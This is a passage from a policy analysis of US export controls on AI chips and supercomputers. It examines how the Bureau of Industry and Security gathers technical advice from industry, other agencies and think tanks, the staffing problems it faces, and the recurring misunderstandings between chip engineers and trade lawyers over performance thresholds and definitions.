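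Brandt was more far-sighted about cloud computing. He suggested that the committee monitor public cloud services when they could handle only tasks that split easily into independent parts. BIS issued its rule on remote access 14 years later.

### Checking what industry says

At the same meeting, a working group reported a proposal to end the control on dry etching equipment, which uses plasma to cut patterns into chips. The group argued that the tools' behaviour was too variable for the usual wording of a control. The control was still in force in July 2014, when SEMI, a trade association for chip manufacturing, told BIS that the control was ineffective because a Chinese supplier already made enough comparable tools.

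According to the Federal Register (2015), BIS officials checked SEMI's claim by consulting other agencies and exporters, then visiting a company in China that made such tools and a factory there that used one. In February 2015, about seven months after SEMI's submission, BIS announced that the claim was correct and that it had proposed removing the control from the Wassenaar list.

SEMI's members stood to gain from the decision, but officials could check the claim themselves because it concerned an existing product. A claim about how much a future chip will help someone train a future model is harder to check, and BIS needs its own engineers to question it.

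### Comments and company briefings

Public comments have the advantage that anyone can read and challenge them. The Export Control Reform Act requires BIS to invite comments on controls for "emerging and foundational" technologies, and since 2018 the agency has sometimes asked for views before drafting such a control, though it did not do so before drafting the 2022 chip limits.

Company briefings are faster and private. The Wire China reports that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke directly with the leaders of many companies after the 2022 rule. The toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research hired a lobbying firm and sent many letters to Congress and federal agencies. A person familiar with their discussions said the toolmakers had convinced many officials that narrowly targeted rules would work. This let them keep a large business in China, the person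 said, and "may actually have been a mistake".

Nvidia had less success at first. "They wanted no line to be drawn," a former senior Commerce official recalled, adding that the company might have had more say over the limit with a different approach. Officials drafting a rule can use an engineer's explanation of the drawbacks of a lower limit, but a company's opposition to any limit does little to help them decide where to set it. Nvidia later got faster results when Jensen Huang took his case directly to President Trump.

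Chip companies' strongest defence is that only they know what a design change costs, which products are coming and what customers will accept instead. Nvidia also disputes that its sales are dangerous, comparing commercial chips to airliners and pickup trucks, which anyone can export. The conflicting accounts of what Nvidia said about chip tracking show that BIS cannot easily check private claims.

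Export controls can also reduce what companies know. Triolo points out in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that US rules forced American toolmakers to withdraw staff from Chinese chip factories. These staff had seen firsthand how Chinese manufacturing was progressing, so the companies now have less to tell the government about it.

### Engineers in other departments

The departments of Defense, Energy and State review licence applications and make their own recommendations. They employ people who understand weapons programmes, and Energy's national laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers.

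Government experts do not always document their reasoning, however. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the first limit under the new supercomputer formula in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). An expert panel convened by the Commerce Department had agreed on the formula, but officials could not show how they had chosen the limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops. They had relied on a public list of supercomputers, with entries supplied by the machines' owners and makers, and could not show how much they had checked it. Commerce had previously imposed extensive conditions on exports of 29 computers. Under the new limit, 28 of them no longer needed a licence.

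Commerce and Defense rejected the criticism, saying they had compared the list with Defense's own test data. GAO replied that the departments had not documented how many machines they compared. In January 2026, BIS similarly gave no technical reason for its new limits on total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth.

The departments also have trouble getting information from BIS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that BIS keeps reports on the reliability of foreign buyers on a classified website that few reviewers in other departments can access. Energy officials said they did not always know that a report existed. Some reviewers had recommended refusing a licence just to start the formal dispute procedure, in which everyone receives more information.

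Conditions that reviewers write into licences can also be removed later. Defense said BIS had removed agreed conditions from seven licences without consulting it. BIS confirmed five of the cases and said the conditions were repetitive or irrelevant. It said it had instead sent such disagreements for discussion since 2023.

### Independent analysts and their funders

Outside analysts can work much faster than a committee. SemiAnalysis published its comparison of the H20 and H100 before the 2023 chip limits took effect. Analysts at think tanks such as CSET, RAND, CNAS, IAPS and the Institute for Progress often publish their calculations. They rely mainly on public information, so they usually know less than companies about future products and less than BIS about licences.

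Think tanks' funding raises a different concern. CSET opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose causes include reducing risks from advanced AI. A think tank with such a funder doesn't lose money when Nvidia loses sales, but it may be more inclined to study and recommend controls, and it may attract staff who already favour them.

Some analysts, including Saif Khan, have moved between think tanks and government. Others have ties to AI developers. Tarun Chhabra, who helped design the 2022 controls, later joined Anthropic, which has supported chip controls and could benefit if Chinese competitors have fewer chips. Some of Sastry's coauthors worked at OpenAI.

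The analysts' best defence is that others can check their published work. For example, the Institute for Progress showed its arithmetic on H20 supercomputers, so readers can see that the answer depends on the number format. Analysts also do not always favour the tightest controls. Khan, for instance, warned against a broad chip ban in 2021. Moving between institutions can be useful too, because few people have worked on both chips and policy.

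Five people told The Wire China that Nvidia representatives had, in private meetings, dismissed supporters of export controls as dumb or uninformed. Such remarks are a weak answer to a published calculation, which Nvidia could correct with better data.

Industry and think tanks also overlap more than the argument over funding implies. Triolo writes for the Asia Society and is a partner at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy. Matthew Borman, who worked at BIS for more than three decades, is now both an expert at the think tank CSIS and a trade lawyer at the firm Akin.

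### How many people BIS has

BIS's own staff have to judge all this advice. GAO found that the agency's funding roughly doubled between the 2013 and 2024 financial years, to about $190 million. Little of the growth in staff went to Export Administration, the part of BIS that writes rules and reviews licence applications:

| | 2013 | Most recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| All funded posts | 403 | 585 (2024) |
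| Export Administration posts | 217 | 218 (2024) |
| Licence applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 (2023) |
| Additions to the Entity List | 185 | 465 (2023) |

Applications per Export Administration post rose from about 114 to 174. More than half of the additional posts went to a new office for the security of communications technology, and most of the rest went to enforcement. GAO counted posts by office, not by profession, so its figures do not show how many engineers BIS had. In March 2024 BIS said it needed more technical experts, but it did not give GAO the model behind its estimate.

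The Wire China reported in September 2025 that BIS had lost at least 30% of its export policy and licensing staff through government cuts and resignations. If those staff correspond roughly to Export Administration, that is about 65 people. Tens of thousands of licence applications were waiting, at least half a year's work at the 2023 rate. Many of the report's sources were anonymous, and BIS did not respond to the publication's questions.

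Specialists left other parts of the government too. The White House closed the National Security Council directorate that had helped design the chip controls, and the State Department closed its office for emerging technology. "Imagine trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists," a former official told The Wire China, referring to the administration as a whole. The State Department said its reorganisation had sped up decisions without weakening its core capabilities. The government also drafted its May 2025 controls on chip-design software without BIS staff, including the agency's remaining experts.

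### Less contact with industry

BIS also cut back its contact with outside experts. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told employees in March 2025 to limit conversations with companies. In June a BIS employee mentioned at an open committee meeting that the agency was working on a rule about subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. By September the public's lines were muted, and open sessions that had once lasted hours were ending in less than a minute, one of them after 36 seconds.

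Keeping future rules secret helps prevent stockpiling, but officials could listen to the public without discussing draft rules. Borman said written comments were the only other established mechanism for this kind of dialogue. Another former official recalled useful recommendations from two freight forwarders who had simply dialled in.

Felice Laird, a trade consultant, was less sure that the open sessions had mattered. She said that senior officials rarely came and that BIS never responded when she urged it in June to replace or formally revoke the AI diffusion framework.

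BIS cancelled every committee meeting from October to December 2025, according to its calendar. A government shutdown may explain all but the December cancellation. A separate body, the President's Export Council Subcommittee on Export Administration, ended on 30 September after President Trump did not renew it, according to the Department of Commerce.

### Proposals for better advice

Triolo proposes a standing technical advisory process with regular updates to the limits. He argues that fixed limits soon fall behind the industry, which in October 2022 no longer considered the 16/14-nanometre generation advanced. A control can be useful even if it starts well below the most advanced products, so that example does not show that the limit was wrong. But regular reviews would make officials explain why they chose a limit and whether the reason still applied.

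On paper, BIS already has much of what such a process needs: committee members with security clearances, quarterly meetings and a remit that includes new regulations. Each chair must also write an annual report with the committee's recommendations. BIS could publish the committee's advice on a rule once the rule is in force, leaving out company secrets. The European Commission's expert advice on training compute is public, so anyone can see where the Commission departed from it.

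An industry committee is less suited to choosing the limit itself. If a member learns that a chip will soon need a licence, the member's employer could profit by speeding up deliveries. Confidentiality rules reduce that risk but do not remove it. BIS can safely ask the committee how to measure performance, but it may need government engineers to work out the limit in secret.

Secondments could supply some engineers. One from a Department of Energy laboratory could join BIS for a year or two and would not have an employer that sells chips. One from a chip company would bring more recent knowledge of products, but would return to that company knowing how officials think. Secondments also do little to help an agency retain knowledge. When GAO asked about the status of BIS's 2016 workforce plan, officials could not fully answer because the employees who had worked on it had left.

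Permanent engineers would solve that problem if BIS could recruit and keep them. Torres Trade Law reports that the administration's 2027 budget request includes money for "specialized engineers and technical experts" in Export Administration. The request would also raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million and add 370 enforcement posts.

Engineers would also need better trade data. Borman told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that companies use only about half of their approved export licences, so counting licences overstates what leaves the country. He wanted BIS to have more data on sensitive goods that leave third countries. Engineers can calculate what a cluster of H100s could train, but they need this data to work out how many H100s have moved from Malaysia to China.

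BIS has not yet worked out how many experts it needs. GAO recommended in June 2025 that BIS write a long-term workforce plan, and the Commerce Department agreed. By December the department had told GAO that it did not plan to respond further to the recommendations, and in May 2026 it had no progress to report.

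## Recurring misunderstandings between chip engineers and trade lawyers

More engineers would help the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) only if they and the agency's lawyers used the same words to mean the same things. The two groups have most often misunderstood each other about where a machine ends, what a chip is for, which speed to count, how much evidence is enough and how long a number stays useful. Other disputes look similar but are about money or policy, so better definitions do not settle them.

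### Where a supercomputer ends

BIS's 2022 control covers supercomputers with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 100 petaflops with 64-bit numbers, or 200 with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), an alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, quotes the wording. The volume is equal to 400 racks, each measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet.

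An engineer would more naturally define a supercomputer by its network than by its volume, because fast links let thousands of chips work on one problem. When a commenter asked whether the type of link mattered, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a typical supercomputer has thousands of cores in one place with a high-speed connection, and that it did not mean computers linked over the internet. It added that this description was not an extra requirement. The legal definition therefore uses volume as a proxy for how close together the cores are, and sets no separate requirement for the network.

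Volume is a poor substitute, partly because chips have become so compact. Nvidia lists the H100 at up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second:

100 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (67 × 10¹²) ≈ 1,500 chips

At eight to a server and four servers to a rack, the chips fill about 47 racks, an eighth of the permitted space. A commenter complained that the threshold was "not difficult" to reach, and that the control might then stop even the sale of a standard laptop for use in such a system. BIS answered that its technical parameters were clear.

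An owner can also spread the machines out. The 2,700 H20s in the Institute for Progress's example would take up 15,300 cubic feet, so giving them slightly more than 2.7 times as much room would put them over the volume limit. The extra cable would hardly matter, since 20 more metres of fibre delay a signal by a tenth of a microsecond. The wording also leaves unclear whether a cluster too big for the limit is exempt because it does not fit, or qualifies because one part of it is fast enough. BIS presumably intended the second reading, since the first would exempt the largest machines.

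Exporters also asked which equipment belongs to a supercomputer. One asked BIS to confirm that a separate data-storage unit was not a "component". BIS disagreed, then said such a unit was neither a computer nor a component of one, and in the next sentence called it a component. An exporter could quote that reply for either answer. In 2023, BIS asked for further comments on the definition of a supercomputer, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*.

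### What a gaming card is for

The 2023 chip limits depend partly on whether a company has "designed or marketed" a chip for data centres. BIS added this test so that its lower limits would not cover a growing number of ordinary chips as they improved.

The RTX 4090, then Nvidia's fastest gaming card, was too powerful for the full exemption that the test gives to weaker consumer chips. Nvidia lists it at 330.3 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a total processing performance (TPP) of:

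330.3 × 16 ≈ 5,285

A seller must notify BIS before exporting a gaming chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more to China. CSET, which treats Nvidia's card as a gaming product, adds that a seller could ship it to a Vietnamese subsidiary of the Chinese company Baidu without a licence. If BIS decided that Nvidia had designed or marketed the card for data centres, both sales would need a full licence, which BIS would probably refuse, even though the card's speed would be the same.

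Engineers have reason to find it odd that export rules can depend on a chip's purpose. Nvidia uses the same processor design in the RTX 4090 and in the L40S, a card it sells for data centres, so examining the silicon does not reveal its purpose. Lawyers are used to proving purpose from brochures, connectors and sales records. One commenter asked BIS to replace "specially designed" with technical limits in several entries. BIS refused because it needed the phrase to define what those entries covered.

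The test has a practical weakness, since it concerns the seller's conduct and not the buyer's. A buyer who fills a server with gaming cards does not change their classification. Above 4,800, the test also left Nvidia with a simple option. In December 2023 it introduced the RTX 4090 D for China, with 14,592 processing cores instead of 16,384. At the same clock speed, its TPP is:

5,285 × 14,592 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 4,707

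That is below 4,800, so as a gaming card it needed no notification. Without a purpose test, however, BIS would have had to either restrict many more gaming cards or leave small data-centre chips unrestricted. The test is a compromise between those results, and no measurement could have replaced it.

### Which speed counts

The RTX 4090 also shows how many speeds one product can have. During training, developers usually keep the running total in each multiply-accumulate step in 32 bits to preserve accuracy, and the card then works at half its top 16-bit rate. Nvidia's advertising uses a much higher figure, which assumes 8-bit numbers and sparsity:

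| Way of measuring the RTX 4090 | Trillion operations per second | Multiplied by bit length |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, sparse, as advertised | 1,321 | 10,570 |
| 16-bit, dense, 16-bit running total | 330 | 5,285 |
| 16-bit, dense, 32-bit running total | 165 | 2,643 |

According to CSET, an exporter has to calculate the dense figure for every bit length the chip supports and use the highest result. That gives 5,285, which determines the card's legal treatment. A developer who has trained models on the card might expect 2,643, and a salesperson might quote the speed behind 10,570. The speeds behind those two figures are also correct.

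Nvidia's B300 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 54,000, compared with 36,000 for the B200, entirely because its 4-bit arithmetic is faster. Both chips have the same speed at 8 bits, so a customer who trains with 8-bit numbers gains no arithmetic speed from the higher TPP.

Nvidia's 4-bit format stores one 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average. Using 4.5 instead of 4 would raise the B300's TPP to about 60,750 and reduce the number of B300s needed to exceed the 2026 threshold for remote access from 223 to 198. Counting only the 4-bit number is the more natural reading, but BIS could remove the doubt with one worked example.

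A chip's TPP can even change during manufacturing. Chipmakers often switch off part of a chip during testing and packaging, so an unpackaged die may have a higher TPP than the finished product, as CSET notes. An engineer who checks only the final data sheet could misclassify a shipment of unfinished dies.

Exporters struggled with the older units too. One asked whether to apply the new chip limit or adjusted peak performance, the formula for computers that counts only 64-bit arithmetic. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the chip limit applies to a single chip, while the older formula adds up performance across several. It accepted that a product could exceed both limits and added a separate paragraph for such products to the computer entry.

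Officials can also misuse technical terms. At the 2022 briefing, Kendler described machines of at least 100 petaflops as "exascale supercomputers", but exascale normally means 1,000 petaflops. The description is easier to defend at lower precision, since the 1,500 H100s in the earlier example would reach about 1,500 petaflops with 16-bit numbers. The regulation itself had the right figure, but anyone who planned from the briefing alone could have been wrong by a factor of ten.

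Rule writers usually choose peak speed deliberately. Suppose a machine has a peak of 110 petaflops but sustains only 75 on a standard test. An engineer would probably use the 75 to compare it with other machines, while the export rule uses the 110. The peak is less realistic, but an exporter can calculate it from published specifications before the buyer switches the machine on.

### When a result becomes evidence

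"Feasible" and "secure" cause trouble because each profession has a sensible meaning for them. In the debate over checking where chips are, the meanings are roughly these:

| | Chip designer | Vendor | Enforcement lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | A prototype works | The company can ship and support it at a reasonable cost | It produces results that can support a case |
| Secure | A defined attack would cost too much | It does not expose customers to new attacks | A dishonest owner cannot plausibly dispute the result |

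A designer and a vendor can therefore give opposite answers without either lying, which may explain part of the dispute over what Nvidia said about tracking. Lawmakers would learn more by asking what a system can prove, about whom, and with what error rate.

Error rates are easy to misread as well. Suppose a country has imported a million chips and smugglers have taken 10,000 of them to China. A location check fails for all 10,000, and also for 1% of the honest owners' 990,000 chips:

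10,000 ÷ (10,000 + 9,900) ≈ 50%

The designer can truthfully say that the check clears 99% of honest owners' chips, but when a chip fails, there is only an even chance that smugglers have taken it. Export law counts awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge. A 50% chance is a weak basis for claiming that, though it is a good reason to send an inspector.

BIS has dealt with a similar problem by choosing evidence that a company can see. A chip factory receives design files from its customers, but CSET reports that factories lack the technology to calculate TPP and performance density from them. In 2023 BIS therefore made two simpler facts a warning sign in Chinese companies' orders. If a product will contain high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, the factory has to investigate before going ahead.

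An H100 would trigger the warning because it has 80 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A copy of the RTX 4090 would not, because it uses ordinary graphics memory, even though its TPP is above 4,800. An engineer could fairly call the test inaccurate, but it is still useful to a lawyer because a factory that ignored both the transistor count and the memory type would find it hard to plead ignorance.

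Engineers and trade lawyers can also misunderstand each other about missing information. An engineer who cannot determine a value reports it as unknown, which suggests no particular action, but under some export rules not knowing is enough to require a licence. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied such a rule to Chinese chip factories in 2022, commenters called it an unprecedented shift of the burden. BIS pointed to a rule on rockets and drones that had worked this way for about 19 years, and to a 2014 rule on Russian oil projects.

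### Chip generations and comment periods

Nvidia now introduces a new data-centre chip or a major upgrade about once a year. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, promised in October 2023 to update the chip rules "at least annually", according to Export Compliance Daily. Even on that schedule, a fault in the rules that appears in the first month can remain for most of a product's life.

The 2023 revision shows how long each stage takes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released it on 17 October, and it took effect a month later. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items; Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023) moved the comment deadline from 18 December to 17 January 2024. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items; Corrections and Clarifications* (BIS, 2024) then corrected errors in the rule, effective 4 April. By then, companies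 had been following the uncorrected text for more than four months.

Designing a new processor takes years, but switching off cores or slowing links on an existing one can take only months. A sudden rule therefore does much more damage to a company that has already paid for a new design than to one that can modify an old chip.

CNAS's *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023) describes the resulting tension. Officials ask companies for technical facts at short notice but do not tell them what rule they are preparing, because they fear that companies will lobby against it or that foreign buyers will stockpile. Companies want earlier warning so that they can rearrange their supply chains. This disagreement over timing can persist even when both sides fully understand each other.

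### The case for a crude number

An engineer may see a fixed limit such as 4,800 as a bad model of a changing technology. For a lawyer, the limit's main purpose is to let people know in advance what they may do. Wilful violations of export law can lead to prison, so a company needs to know whether an export is legal before it ships. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily described the 2023 limits as a "bright line".

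A fixed numerical limit is also easier to audit. An inspector can repeat the calculation from the same data sheet years later and get the same answer. If the limit depended on the state of the art, the inspector would first have to establish what that was on the day of shipment. Companies that sell equally powerful chips also face the same restrictions under a fixed limit, which may not be true under a test based on marketing.

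With a moving limit, a company can relax an export control by releasing a faster chip, without any official deciding that the older chips have become safe to sell. Suppose BIS restricted every chip with at least half the TPP of the fastest chip on sale. With the H100 as the fastest, the limit would be 7,920. When Nvidia launched the B200, with a TPP of 36,000, the limit would rise to 18,000 and the H100 would no longer be restricted.

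Simplicity matters because so many people have to apply the rule. One commenter estimated that the 2022 controls affected tens of millions of components, software products and pieces of technology, each of which needed marking or analysis. Another warned that companies would block lawful trade to be safe. The Bureau of Industry and Security denied that only a handful of experts could understand the rule, but simplified the calculation.

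None of this justifies leaving a limit unchanged for years. A regulator can publish a schedule of future limits, as BIS did for national data-centre operators in the diffusion framework. Companies then know each limit in advance, although the schedule may be wrong if chips improve faster or slower than expected.

### Mistake, self-interest or disagreement

In each of the six cases, somebody offered relevant technical knowledge, but it had very different effects:

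| Case | Technical input | Change in the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip limits, 2022–2023 | Advisers clarified how to measure speed; reports described chips with slower links | BIS dropped the link condition and added performance density | The A800 and H800 needed licences; the H20 did not |
| Training thresholds | Estimates of training compute; expert advice to the EU | BIS proposed a fuller definition of training; the EU published detailed counting rules | The US rule never became final; the EU can now impose fines |
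| Diffusion framework | Projected cluster sizes | BIS set quotas in TPP and a limit of 10²⁶ operations for model weights | BIS never enforced it |
| H20 | Calculations of inference speed | Officials began to consider memory bandwidth | The US blocked sales, then allowed them |
| Location checks | A working test on H100s | Congress widened the list of accepted methods | No law by early December 2026; Nvidia began requiring its own software |
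| Cloud access | Proposals for compute thresholds and customer checks | BIS required a licence above 12 million TPP | In force, with several terms still unclear |

Asking what would change each side's mind helps classify a dispute. If a shared definition or a missing fact would settle it, it is a misunderstanding. If one side already knows the fact but gains by hiding or exaggerating it, it is a conflict of interest, and officials need evidence from someone else. If both sides accept the same facts and still want different outcomes, they disagree about policy.

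In setting the 2022 chip limits, BIS made a factual mistake about chips with slower links. Nvidia, which designed the A800 around the wording of the limits, had a conflict of interest. The White House and the Commerce Department later had a policy disagreement over where to set the limit. An extra engineer at BIS might have prevented the mistake but could not have settled the disagreement.

Officials may have disagreed about the H20's military value, but the commerce secretary himself linked the July 2025 reversal on the chip to trade negotiations. Better technical advice on memory bandwidth would not have prevented the reversal.

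The test is harder to apply to a company's private statements. A vendor that calls a requirement infeasible may be protecting sales, expressing an honest concern about cost, or both. A self-interested claim can still be true. BIS, for example, confirmed the industry's claim about Chinese etching tools.

### Methods that have worked, and their limits

Officials can test a draft rule against real products before publishing it. CSET ran a similar test on more than 100 chips after the 2023 limits came out, using public specifications, though it could not find the die area of some. BIS could do the same privately, without warning buyers. Such a test would have shown officials that their draft covered the small L4 and the RTX 4090, and they could then have decided whether to cover them.

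A catalogue of existing products would not have contained the A800, so officials also need to consider chips that do not yet exist. They can do this by taking each restricted chip and lowering one specification at a time until the chip falls outside the rule. For the A100 in 2022, this would quickly have produced a chip with full processing speed and slower links. An engineer could then have estimated how well it would train a model.

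The wording should also be tested on exporters' own systems. The 2022 rule covered products listed under other entries if they met or exceeded the chip limits. Exporters objected that their software could not handle what was in effect double classification. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the general phrase with nine named entries, each with a new paragraph ending in ".z", so exporters can now limit their search to those entries. BIS learned of the problem from public comments, but a few committee members with security clearances could have tested the draft by using it to classify sample products.

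The government can sometimes do a difficult measurement once so that thousands of exporters do not have to. One commenter asked for a list of known sites because a Chinese computer site might be below the supercomputer threshold on the day of a sale and exceed it after an unannounced upgrade. BIS had already tightened the restrictions on 28 listed Chinese organisations that it linked to supercomputers or advanced chips, and it promised to add more. Exporters still have their own duty, because the control also applies to unlisted buyers.

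CNAS recommends formal arrangements with universities, think tanks and federally funded research centres for cases where only companies with a stake in the outcome can supply the facts. These institutions could check specifications without employing anyone who sells the product. CNAS is itself a think tank that might receive such work, and it reports no trial of the idea.

BIS has also improved its rules by moving informal answers into the binding text. In January 2023 it published answers about what American citizens and companies could do for Chinese chip factories, and in October it wrote them into the regulation. Before BIS publishes such answers, an engineer and a lawyer could each use them to classify the same few products. This test would probably have shown that the reply about data storage gave two opposite answers.
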